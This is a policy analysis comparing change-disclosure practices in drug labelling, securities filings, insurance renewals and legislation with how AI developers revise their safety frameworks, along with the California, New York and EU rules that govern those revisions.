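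Publicity and new rules probably caused much of the fall in varenicline prescriptions among veterans. A series of newspaper reports accused the veterans' health system of experimenting on patients, and a congressional committee held a hearing on varenicline with the phrase "suicide-inducing drug" in its title. The health system then sent its own warnings and required doctors to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing it. Prescriptions in Medicaid fell by 38% over the same year, a little over half the percentage drop among veterans. Desai and colleagues thought the additional measures for veterans likely explained the difference.

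The recovery was slower than the fall. By the end of 2018, two years after FDA removed the boxed warning, 18,909 veterans a quarter were receiving varenicline, 58% of the peak. Part of the increase came before the removal, and prescribers may have responded to the trial results themselves, so these figures can't show how much effect removing the warning had.

Machado, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees*, looked at the removal more closely. The average monthly rate rose by a third, from 1.14 prescriptions per 1,000 people in the year before the removal to 1.52 in the year after. But use had already been rising, and a steadily rising rate will have a higher average in the second year even if nothing happens in between. When the researchers allowed for the earlier trend, they found no significant change in its slope after December 2016.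 They concluded that removing the warning may have had a short-term influence, but that use changed little overall.

A warning can do harm when people still remember it after the evidence has changed. Desai and colleagues estimated that the fall in varenicline use may have led to 454 deaths among veterans who would otherwise have stopped smoking. The number is very uncertain because the estimate assumes that use would have stayed at its 2008 level and relies on success rates from other groups of patients. Harm is still plausible, because varenicline works better than the alternatives.

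#### Menopausal hormone therapy

FDA began a much larger removal in November 2025, when it moved to take several statements out of the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone therapy. The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Labeling Changes to Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* reports that 29 companies proposed new labels at FDA's request. FDA approved label changes for a first batch of six products and announced that it had removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from their boxed warnings.

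Someone who knew only that would not know what happened to each warning. The warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the labels, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). FDA recommended removing the dementia warning from the label altogether, according to RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies*. It also recommended dropping the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time. Products that contain only oestrogen and act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining, according to The Medical Letter.

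FDA moved some warnings to other parts of the label, deleted another and kept one for certain products. "Removed from the boxed warning" is accurate for both heart disease and dementia, but a doctor looking up these risks will find only one of them in the new label. Readers face the same difficulty when an AI developer moves commitments into companion documents.

Prescribing of menopause hormone therapy has risen, but it is too early to say how much of the increase is due to the labels. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026) discusses records from 103,488 women aged 40 to 69 in the Johns Hopkins health system. Quarterly orders per 1,000 patients stayed between 18 and 28 until the end of 2024, climbed from 35 to 50 during 2025, and reached 61 in the first quarter of 2026.

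The last quarterly increase, 11 orders per 1,000, was about twice the 2025 average and could reflect FDA's decision. But it is one data point from one health system, with no comparison group, and menopause was getting a lot of coverage in the press and on social media at the time. Sarnak noted that the data ended too soon to assess the decision fully.

Any early effect probably came more from the announcement than from the labels. FDA publicised its decision in November 2025 but approved the new labels in batches, so doctors and patients could act on the news almost a year before three oestrogen patches got their new labels on 30 October 2026. Demand was already high by then, and *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action* (Miller, 2026) had reported shortages in September.

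### What AI developers could copy

The most useful parts of the American system are the simplest: a dated list of changes at the front, marks beside the changed text and a minimum time that entries stay listed. Keeping entries for a year would suit a company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic does, because someone who had missed several revisions could catch up from the newest document. Developers should not copy FDA's practice of showing only the latest date for each subsection, since that could hide earlier changes to a threshold that had changed three times. They should also add the old wording and the direction of the change, which drug labels leave out.

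Doctors can manage without the old wording partly because FDA reviews the evidence for a looser warning, and it decides how the manufacturer should identify a deletion. PolicyRisk's *FDA Drafts Rules for Updating Drug Safety Labels* (2025) describes the agency's power to require a manufacturer to change a label when new risks emerge. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether to loosen a commitment, so readers need more than a section number and a date to check the decision. Frameworks also lack the fixed, numbered sections that let FDA specify in advance which changes count.

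Drug regulators also have the advantage of knowing who prescribes. A manufacturer can write to doctors and pharmacists as a group, but nobody has a list of everyone who relies on a safety framework. Still, a developer knows its business customers, auditors, employees and the regulators it reports to, and could email them a short notice of each material change. The British figures suggest that these emails would reach more people than a changelog on a web page, though nobody should expect the same 47%.

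The notice should probably state the most important change first. If doctors took in "this drug may cause cancer" and missed the details about who was at risk, busy customers are likely to take in "the safety policy has changed" and miss which safeguard changed. By analogy with the Irish recommendation, a company choosing a model for a sensitive task might be more likely to notice a changed safeguard on the page where it selects the model than in a separate policy document.

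The success of a change notice would be much harder to measure for AI documents. A doctor who reads about a dangerous drug combination can stop prescribing it, and researchers can count the prescriptions. A journalist who reads that a threshold has been loosened may write an article, ask a question or do nothing, and none of these responses reliably shows whether the notice worked. The effect that drug restrictions have on prescribing has no equivalent for AI documents, because it depends on the regulator's authority over the drug, not on how well anyone explained the change.

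The incentives of drug manufacturers and AI developers differ most when a warning is removed or a commitment is weakened. A manufacturer whose drug loses a warning can expect to sell more of it, so it has a strong incentive to tell doctors. A developer that weakens a safety commitment is more likely to face criticism and gains little from emailing its customers about the change. Developers may therefore readily send notices about stronger safeguards but not about weaker ones, unless they commit in advance to sending both or a regulator requires it.

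## How investors and customers respond to disclosed changes

Investors have a stronger reason than doctors to notice when a document changes, because they can make money by noticing first. Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must file an annual report and three quarterly reports each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online for free. Yet Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) found in *Lazy Prices* that investors mostly missed changes in the wording of these reports, often for months.

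### Measuring how much a report changed

The study covered about 345,000 annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. Cohen and colleagues compared each report with its equivalent from a year earlier, because a company's spring and autumn reports differ for seasonal reasons. They scored each pair on four measures of similarity, where 1 means the texts are the same.

Two of the measures depend on which words the texts share. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Cosine similarity also takes account of how often each word appears. If word i appears aᵢ times in the old text and bᵢ times in the new one, then:

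cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The other two measures are based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and on the number of words that a tool like Microsoft Word's "Track Changes" marks as altered.

For example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six distinct words. Their Jaccard similarity is 5/6, or 0.83, and their cosine similarity is 5 ÷ (√5 × √6), or 0.91. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only "we" and "expect" with the first sentence, so the scores fall to 2/8, or 0.25, and 2 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.40.

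None of this captures meaning. Suppose a safety framework contains the sentence "We will test every model before release", and the developer is considering two replacements.

| New sentence | Jaccard | Cosine | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| We may test every model before release | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/7 = 0.86 | Weaker |
| Before release we will test all models | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/7 = 0.71 | None |

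On both measures, the harmless rewording looks like the bigger change. This error matters less in a study of 345,000 reports, where many such errors average out. Someone checking a single framework can't rely on averaging and would do better to apply the six-part test to each commitment.

### What happened to share prices

Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five equal groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the group with the least change and betting against the group with the most. Each company stayed in its group for three months, starting the month after it filed a report, so the strategy used only text that was already public.

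When the researchers weighted companies by market value, the strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to about 7% a year. The result depended on the similarity measure and on which well-known patterns in share returns they adjusted for. The 1.88% a month given in the study's abstract is for changes to only one section of the reports, on risk factors. It is also the highest result among many combinations of section, measure and weighting, and the researchers describe their results by section as suggestive rather than definitive.

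The researchers classified 86% of the changes as negative in tone, and companies that changed their reports more went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies. The law may partly explain why most changes were negative, since shareholders often sue companies for leaving out bad news but rarely for leaving out good news.

Share prices did not react noticeably when companies filed heavily changed reports, but they drifted down over the next six months and did not recover. Cohen and colleagues concluded that investors had not noticed the changes, because prices would not have fallen later if investors had read them and correctly judged them unimportant. The average annual report in the study was about 44,500 words long. The researchers also cite an earlier count in which investors downloaded a typical company's annual report from the SEC's site only 28 times immediately after it came out,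 although many investors get the reports from other services.

The edits can be small, as they were at Baxter International, a medical products company. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned that further charges related to its Colleague infusion pumps were possible. In the next report, filed on 23 February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Mentions of the pump rose from 28 to 79. The share price barely moved for two months. Then the New York Times reported in late April that regulators were tightening their oversight of such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

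The researchers picked this case because they knew it ended in a recall, and many companies add a word like "substantial" without a recall following. Still, anyone who had compared the two paragraphs in February would have known that Baxter had become more worried.

### When a report drew attention to its own changes

Almost every table in a financial report gives the previous year's figures next to the current ones, because a sales figure means little without a comparison. The report's text is not presented this way, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that this was why investors missed changes to it.

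The SEC records which computers download each report, so the researchers could estimate what share of readers had opened both this year's report and last year's. When that share was larger, changes between the reports predicted later returns less well, and the company's share price reacted soon after filing. A one standard deviation increase in the share reduced the predictive power by about 22% on one of the four similarity measures. The reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level on only two of the four, so this is moderate evidence that comparing versions helps.

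The second test is closer to what an AI developer could do. About a third of the reports contained explicit comparisons with an earlier period, such as "compared to last year" near a word like "sales" or "earnings". The strategy earned a negligible 0.09% a month among companies that made such comparisons, and 0.53% among those that didn't.

This is consistent with the idea that readers notice changes when the text points to them, but it is limited evidence. The companies chose whether to make comparisons, and those that did may have been more open in other ways. A company could also compare its sales with last year's without mentioning that it had rewritten a warning elsewhere. The gap between the two results could also be due to chance. The published figures imply standard errors of about 0.26 and 0.15 percentage points. If the two results are independent, the difference of 0.44 points has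 a standard error of about 0.30, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

### Whether the effect has survived machine readers

The effect doesn't seem to have vanished, though later studies disagree about where it appears. One would expect it to shrink, because investment firms have used software to read company filings for years and language models have made it much easier to compare two long documents.

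Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attentive Options Traders*, found that some investors do read the changes promptly. They examined 28,704 annual reports from 1996 to 2017, from companies with traded options on their shares. After a company filed a heavily changed report, put options, which gain value when the share price falls, became more expensive relative to options that gain value when it rises. This lasted for about seven weeks. It happened mainly when the changed text contained many negative words, so the traders were probably responding to the meaning of the changes and not just their number.

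The share price still took months to adjust. The delayed effect was about 0.6% a month among smaller companies with options, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect among larger companies with options, members of the S&P 500, or companies without options. Their explanation is that informed investors prefer options when they are available, and the information is slow to move from the options market to the share price. When there are no options, they argue, these investors trade the shares directly and the price adjusts sooner.

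The result for large companies conflicts with a test by the investment firm Research Affiliates. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nguyen and Shim (2026) sorted the 1,000 largest US companies from 1995 to 2025 into three groups by Jaccard similarity. The companies that changed their reports most trailed the full set by about 1.5% a year, and those that changed them least beat it by 1.4%, a gap of about 2.9 percentage points a year. The gap was 4.1 points in 2015–2025, the decade after the original study's data ended.

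Nguyen and Shim used quarterly reports as well as annual ones, and they covered eight years that Cheng and colleagues did not. Either difference might explain the disagreement. Research Affiliates also has a commercial interest in finding signals like this one. The authors themselves point out that the last decade was unusually good for large, established companies, which tend to have stable reports.

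They expect the effect to last, partly because making filings easier to read doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them, and partly because companies will always have legal reasons to slip bad news into a revised filing. They also suggest that investors demand compensation for the uncertainty that a rewrite signals. This is less convincing, because companies that heavily changed their filings would then have earned higher returns afterwards, and they earned lower ones.

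Another general reason for doubt is that many patterns in share returns that looked profitable in the original data have mostly disappeared. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) re-examined published patterns and found that since 2005, the median pattern had earned only about 0.07% a month before trading costs in the stocks that make up the top 90% of the market by value. That figure is not specific to changed reports.

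Other work suggests that prices still don't reflect everything in public text. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) used twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025, each as a snapshot of what had been published by a certain date, and extracted information associated with later share returns. *From Text to Alpha* (2025) tracked which performance measures companies emphasized from one earnings call to the next. Shifts in emphasis predicted returns when a language model identified them, but not when simpler software did, which treated "Total revenue" and "Blackwell revenue" (sales of one Nvidia product line) as the same measure.

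That result is encouraging for automated monitoring of AI documents, where the hard part is also telling a change in meaning from a change in wording. The financial evidence as a whole suggests that cheap machine reading helps people discover changes sooner but doesn't guarantee that they will, even when they could profit from it.

### Last year's premium on insurance renewal notices

An experiment can isolate the effect of showing a change, which studies of company reports can't easily separate from everything else about a company. In 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, began a randomised trial of renewal notices, and it published the results in *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (2015). Most British home and motor policies renew automatically each year at a price the insurer chooses, and many customers let them renew.

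The trial involved more than 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers, according to the FCA's proposal for new rules. FinCap, which summarises research on helping people manage money, reports that 4,000 of them also answered a follow-up survey. The FCA tested four changes to what customers received: last year's premium beside the new one, simpler wording, a leaflet about shopping around, and a reminder.

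Showing last year's premium had the largest effect, leading between 11% and 18% more home insurance customers to switch insurer or negotiate a lower price. These increases are relative, so if 20 in every 100 customers would have acted anyway, an 18% increase would raise that to about 24. The other three changes had little or no effect.

Customers in every group could have found their old premium in last year's letter or an old bank statement, so the trial held availability roughly constant and varied only whether the old figure was in front of them when they had to decide. Of all the evidence on revised documents, this trial gives the clearest support for putting the old version next to the new one. Simpler wording didn't have the same effect, presumably because customers already understood the new price but had nothing to compare it with.

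However, the trial found no effect on switching in motor insurance, according to Frontier Economics' *Notice the difference*. Perhaps motor customers were already more used to shopping around, leaving less room for a notice to help.

#### What happened when the FCA made it a rule

According to CMS Law-Now's *Increased transparency and engagement at renewal in general insurance markets* (2016), the FCA made new rules in August 2016 and gave insurers until 1 April 2017 to comply, three months longer than first planned. The FCA's *An evaluation of our general insurance renewal transparency intervention* lists three requirements. Insurers had to show last year's premium so that customers could easily compare it with the new one. They had to encourage customers to check their cover and tell them they could shop around. From the fourth renewal onwards, they had to include an additional message,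 with set wording, about shopping around.

Frontier Economics reports that the rules affected switching less than expected, and that the pattern across home and motor insurance was almost the opposite of the one in the trial. However, renewal prices fell. The FCA's explanation was that insurers had responded to the rules, presumably by cutting renewal prices so that fewer customers would leave.

If that is right, disclosure worked mainly by changing what insurers did. A modest effect on switching doesn't mean that the rules failed, because a customer who gets a smaller increase has less reason to switch. But multiplying the trial's result by the number of policies would not have predicted the outcome, because the rules applied to the whole market at once, while the trial changed the notices of only some customers at three firms, which had little reason to change their pricing in response.

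Insurers also had some choice in how they complied. Daley, writing for the consumer group Fairer Finance, noted that some had displayed last year's premium prominently, which implies that others had not. A rule that specifies what to show but not where allows such differences. The FCA did not rely on the notices alone, and from January 2022 it banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new customers.

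### Two rules that require a comparison

Regulators and legislators have also adopted rules that require them to show what they change. Two American examples are useful because they deal with text, which is harder to compare than a price.

An investment adviser registered with the SEC must give clients a brochure, Part 2A of Form ADV, which describes the adviser's fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. Under Item 2 of the form, an adviser that has made material changes since its last annual update must give the date of that update and discuss the changes on the cover page, on the next page or in a separate document that accompanies the brochure.

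The adviser then has 120 days from the end of its financial year to send each existing client either the new brochure with the summary or the summary alone with an offer of the full brochure. It doesn't have to give the summary to new clients, who never relied on the old text. AI developers could make the same distinction, because a list of changes is useful to customers who read the last framework but may confuse those who didn't.

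An investment adviser's summary of changes to Form ADV must "identify and discuss" the material ones, which requires more than the section number and date given on a drug label. But the adviser decides which changes are material and doesn't have to quote the old wording. In 2017, SEC examiners listed inaccurate and late Form ADV filings among the problems they found most often. That finding covers the whole form, so it doesn't show how well advisers write the summaries or whether clients read them.

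The second example comes from Congress. American bills often amend existing law through instructions that make no sense on their own, such as "strike 'shall' and insert 'may' in section 12(b)". Under the Ramseyer rule in the House of Representatives and the Cordon rule in the Senate, a committee that reports such a bill must print the affected passages of the law with the changes marked. Deleted words are typically in brackets or struck through, and new words are in italics. An invented example is "The agency ~~shall~~ *may* inspect each site every year."

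This redline has two advantages over the ones Anthropic publishes. It shows changes to the law as it stands, so readers don't need to know which earlier bill introduced the wording. It also comes before the vote, while legislators can still object. When a developer publishes a redline with its new framework, it has already decided on the changes.

Both rules apply only to committee reports, so a bill that skips committee can avoid them, and a comparison goes out of date if legislators later amend the bill. The House can also waive its rule, and a Senate committee can omit the comparison to save time. In 2022 the House gave its staff software that produces such comparisons automatically, including between two drafts of a bill. This suggests that staff wanted comparisons more often than the rule provided them, but it doesn't show that a comparison has ever changed a vote.

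### How far this applies to AI documents

The first lesson, that publishing a text doesn't mean people read it, applies well to AI frameworks. Shareholders can lose money by missing a change, yet many missed changes they could have found by comparing two public documents. AI frameworks have fewer readers, who have less to gain from spotting a change, so one could easily go unnoticed for longer. For example, Zhu's comparison of Anthropic's version 3.0 came about six months after the release and still found changes that earlier commentary had not mentioned.

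Many people read safety frameworks professionally, but their expertise may not solve this problem for other readers. Company reports have expert readers too. A few of them, the options traders, responded to changes within weeks, but most investors didn't benefit from what those traders knew until much later.

In a market, one person's discovery can reach everyone else through the price. A trader who spots a warning and sells pushes the price down, if only slightly, and other investors see the new price without reading the report. Safety frameworks have no similar mechanism, so a researcher who finds a weakened commitment has to write about it, and other people have to read what the researcher wrote. But researchers and journalists gain by publishing what they find, whereas a trader profits by keeping quiet until the trade is done. One careful reader may therefore be enough for an AI document,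 if that reader has an audience and time to compare the versions.

Share price movements after a framework revision would probably be meaningless as a measure of investor response, even for publicly traded developers such as Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft. A loosened safeguard would have little effect on these companies' value and might even raise expected profits. Securities filings offer a better test. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identified 2,367 passages that disclose an AI risk in the annual and quarterly reports of 328 companies involved in AI incidents. Researchers could measure how those passages change from year to year and whether investors respond.

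Putting the old text next to the new should also help readers of AI documents, but probably less than it helped insurance customers, who could easily see that £450 is more than £380. A reader who sees "separate internal reviewers" next to "comprehensive internal feedback" doesn't have to find the old text, but still has to work out which promise is stronger, and may need to know how the company is organised to do so. That is a reason to state whether each change strengthens or weakens the promise, as well as quoting both versions.

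Insurance customers also got the comparison just when they had to make a choice, and they could act on it with a phone call. Most readers of a safety framework don't face a decision like this, but a few do. A business customer decides whether to renew a contract or move to a new model, an auditor decides what to test, and an employee decides whether to report a possible breach. A notice that quotes the old and new commitments would be most useful to them when they are making these decisions, and a developer knows when its customers' contracts come up for renewal.

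Having to print each old commitment beside its replacement might also make a developer think harder before weakening one. The later history of the insurance rules suggests this, since insurers seem to have changed their prices because they knew customers would see the old ones. But insurers were afraid of losing customers, and few customers appear to choose an AI model by reading its developer's framework. The pressure on developers would come mostly from critics, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have so far been willing to put up with criticism. Some developers might respond by writing vaguer commitments in the first place, since it is hard to show that a vague promise has become weaker.

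## What the law requires when a framework or model report changes

California, the European Union and New York all have rules requiring developers to explain revisions to their safety frameworks, but none clearly requires them to identify every commitment they changed. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

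### The duties in each place

California's law, SB 53, puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

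The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act doesn't define "material modification", so the developer initially decides whether it has to justify a change. The six-part test examines one commitment at a time, but the act refers to a modification of the framework, so a developer could argue that changing one footnote isn't material. Anthropic's 2025 change to its insider footnote could have been judged either material or immaterial.

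The EU's AI Act sets duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to write a changelog for "any update" of their framework, even one they consider immaterial. The changelog must describe how and why the framework changed and give a version number and date. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

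Signatories must also give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it. They have to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code doesn't explicitly require the summary to include the changelog.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word. One small difference that could matter is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as thresholds and outside testing, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

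| | California | EU Code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A material modification | Any update | A material modification |
| What the developer owes | The new text and a justification | The new text and a changelog with reasons | The new text and a justification |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after approval | 30 days |
| Who sees it | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public |
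| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | None for the AI Office; security and commercial details in the public summary | Same as California |
| Public archive of old versions | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Enforcement | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | European Commission, under the AI Act | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

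AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the full act, includes the California penalties. New York originally planned fines ten times as high, $10 million and then $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Code is only one way to comply with the Act, so a poor changelog would not automatically lead to a fine.

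The law does little to preserve old versions. An early print of New York's RAISE bill would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The final act has no such clause. In both states, a developer that redacts a document must keep the hidden information for five years, but one that publishes the full text and later takes it down has no equivalent duty. These rules do not appear to forbid Anthropic's withdrawal of three versions of its compliance framework.

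Redactions could also hide a change completely. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a commentator named Agarwal expects companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than the reports they publish with each model. Both states require a developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why. But if a developer rewrites a passage that is redacted in both public versions, a reader comparing them will see no difference.

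### When the risk judgment changes but the framework doesn't

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For large developers, the report must summarise the assessment of catastrophic risk and its results, and it can be part of a system card. The developer doesn't have to compare the results with its judgment of the previous model. If it revises its judgment of a model already on the market but doesn't modify the model, it doesn't have to publish a new report. New York's act has the same rule.

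Some changed judgments will reach California's government but not the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The EU Code goes further. Each signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, in which it justifies why it considers a model's risks acceptable and names conditions under which that justification would fail. It must update the report if something "materially undermines" the justification. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Every updated report needs its own changelog and should normally reach the AI Office within five business days.

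The Code doesn't clearly require signatories to compare a model with its predecessor, which is the comparison a reader of two system cards would want. Signatories must describe how test scores compare "across the model versions", but the Code uses "versions" mainly for variants of the same model, such as one with extra tools.

In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its AI research threshold. It based the determination on future models, so California's rule on newly released models did not clearly cover it. The Code, however, requires a framework to estimate when the company expects to exceed the highest risk tier it has reached, and the company must keep that estimate up to date. In July, Anthropic had aligned the automated research tier in its compliance framework with the same threshold, so the determination may have required an update and a changelog for the AI Office.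 It is not publicly known whether Anthropic sent one.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the duties into their own documents

Section 7.1 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document from May 2026, sets out how OpenAI will revise the framework. The company's lawyers oversee the process and decide which updates the framework needs. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI promises to record "changes and justifications for material updates" in a changelog and publish it within 30 days.

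OpenAI's commitment combines California's deadline with the EU's changelog. It goes beyond California's law because OpenAI promises to publish the changes as well as the reasons for them. It is narrower than the Code, which requires a changelog for any update. OpenAI may still write a changelog for every update it gives the AI Office, because this document is only the public summary of the framework it uses for EU purposes.

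In the document's introduction, OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. It designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and writes that its practices under the Preparedness Framework may go further. If OpenAI's promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework drops a commitment that appears nowhere else, OpenAI could argue that California's rule doesn't apply and that it owes no justification.

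California's Attorney General could reasonably reply that the Preparedness Framework fits SB 53's definition of a framework, which is based on function: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". Nobody appears to have tested either argument.

OpenAI's section on Model Reports also departs from the Code. Under the Code, a company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". (Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances include access to tools.) OpenAI writes that it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Under that wording, a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable might not need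 an update. OpenAI's document doesn't change what the company agreed to by signing the Code, but staff who followed only that document could miss a required update.

Anthropic's equivalent is section 7.1 of its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu says it follows California's wording almost exactly and adds a changelog. Anthropic commits to publishing the changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update.

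In its entry for 24 July 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the number of the revised section, named the automated research threshold, and explained that the change aligned the document with version 3.4 of its main policy. It did not state whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach. The reference to version 3.4 helps, because Anthropic published a redline of that version.

### Enforcement so far

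As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have taken public action over a revised framework. There also appears to be no official guidance on what makes a modification material or how detailed a changelog must be.

xAI's June 2026 revision would be an obvious case to examine. Zhu found 44 material changes in it and no published account of any kind. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the revision was a material modification, California's law required a published justification by the end of July. xAI had renamed its document a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework two days before the law took effect, which suggests that it expected the law to apply. It may have published a justification that Zhu did not find, and only the Attorney General can bring a case.

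Regulators could also use a broader rule in both states, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. This could plausibly cover a developer that describes a weakened commitment as unchanged in its changelog. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect many developers who call a change "minor" because they believe it is.

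Both state laws may face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The case for an enumeration duty

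Zhu proposes an enumeration duty that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment, and whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu argues that developers can satisfy the current rules without doing this.

Microsoft's changelog entry about "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", for example, describes how the framework changed and gives a reason, so on a plain reading it meets the Code's requirement. It could also serve as a justification in California. But it does not disclose that Microsoft had doubled the maximum time between reviews. About a third of the material changes in Zhu's study had an account of this kind. The strict silent revision rate was no lower after California's law took effect than before.

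A justification also covers only the changes that the developer chooses to discuss. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the pause commitment, but did not mention that it had stopped promising to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A list of changes without reasons, however, would leave readers unable to tell a sensible correction from a retreat, as Stelling and colleagues found. The duty to list changes should therefore add to the existing duties, not replace them.

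Requiring developers to describe each changed commitment might not need a new law everywhere. Under its introductory provisions, the Code has to be read in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could specify that describing "how" a framework changed means describing each changed commitment. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, but it is unclear whether it could use that power to impose this requirement. California would probably need legislation. From 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend updates to some of the definitions in California's act each year, but "material modification" is not among the terms it must review.

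### The case against it

The easiest objection to answer is that listing the changes would take too much work. The eight revisions with a written account had 49 material changes on average. If each entry took an hour, which is a guess, one person could write the list for an average revision in little more than a week. The duty would also apply to few companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has a statement from the lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter, who wrote that they had assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 providers.

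Delay might be a more serious problem, because a developer could put off a useful update to avoid the paperwork. Anthropic published four redlined versions in just over three months of 2026, which suggests that the paperwork doesn't cause much delay. But the one Zhu traced was a small revision, and Anthropic's largest revision had no redline.

Companies may also worry about lawsuits, since each entry marked "weakened" would be easy to quote in court. Neither state lets private parties sue a company for describing its revisions poorly, but both leave other legal remedies in place, so shareholders could still use a list of changes as evidence. No lawsuit appears to have depended on a framework's changelog so far. Shareholders also sue companies for leaving out bad news, so a complete list could reduce that risk even though it gives plaintiffs more to quote.

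Penalties for honest mistakes would be a fairer concern. The good-faith exception in both state laws covers misleading statements but not the failure to publish a compliant document. If a state made the list a required document, a company could face a penalty for overlooking one change out of 86. Careful readers also disagree about whether some changes are material. In the blind recoding of Zhu's disputed passages, 7% of materiality decisions differed from Zhu's. Extending the exception to reasonable omissions would largely solve this problem.

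Developers are likely to comply in form only unless the rule is specific. Zhu acknowledges that a developer could publish a redline with every edit marked and leave readers to find the material ones, yet argues that a redline would satisfy the enumeration duty. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state each change's direction. Numbered lists aren't enough either, because OpenAI published a twelve-item changelog and still did not clearly announce 57% of its material changes. A rule that required the old wording, the new wording and the direction of each change would be harder to satisfy with a vague entry. The AI Office could check a sample of entries against the texts it already receives.

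The objection that companies would promise less, or promise more vaguely, is harder to answer. A developer with few specific commitments would have little to list when it revised them. SB 53 already creates this incentive. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by committing to less.

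Companies show some signs of having responded to this incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a legal framework separate from their main safety policy, and Gallagher criticised Anthropic's for being much thinner than the policy. Microsoft cited its legal obligations when it moved to yearly reviews, the longest interval that both California and the EU Code allow.

Weakenings made up 78% of the material changes to existing commitments in the six traced revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026, and 72% in the six after it. The overall figures therefore don't show that companies weakened their frameworks more after the law took effect. They also can't show what the companies would have promised without the law. The comparison covers the companies' main frameworks, not the separate ones written for legal compliance.

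A requirement to list changes would discourage developers from replacing a precise promise with a vague one, because they would have to list the change as a weakening. But once the promise was vague, later revisions would contain little to report. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" might help if the state enforces it.

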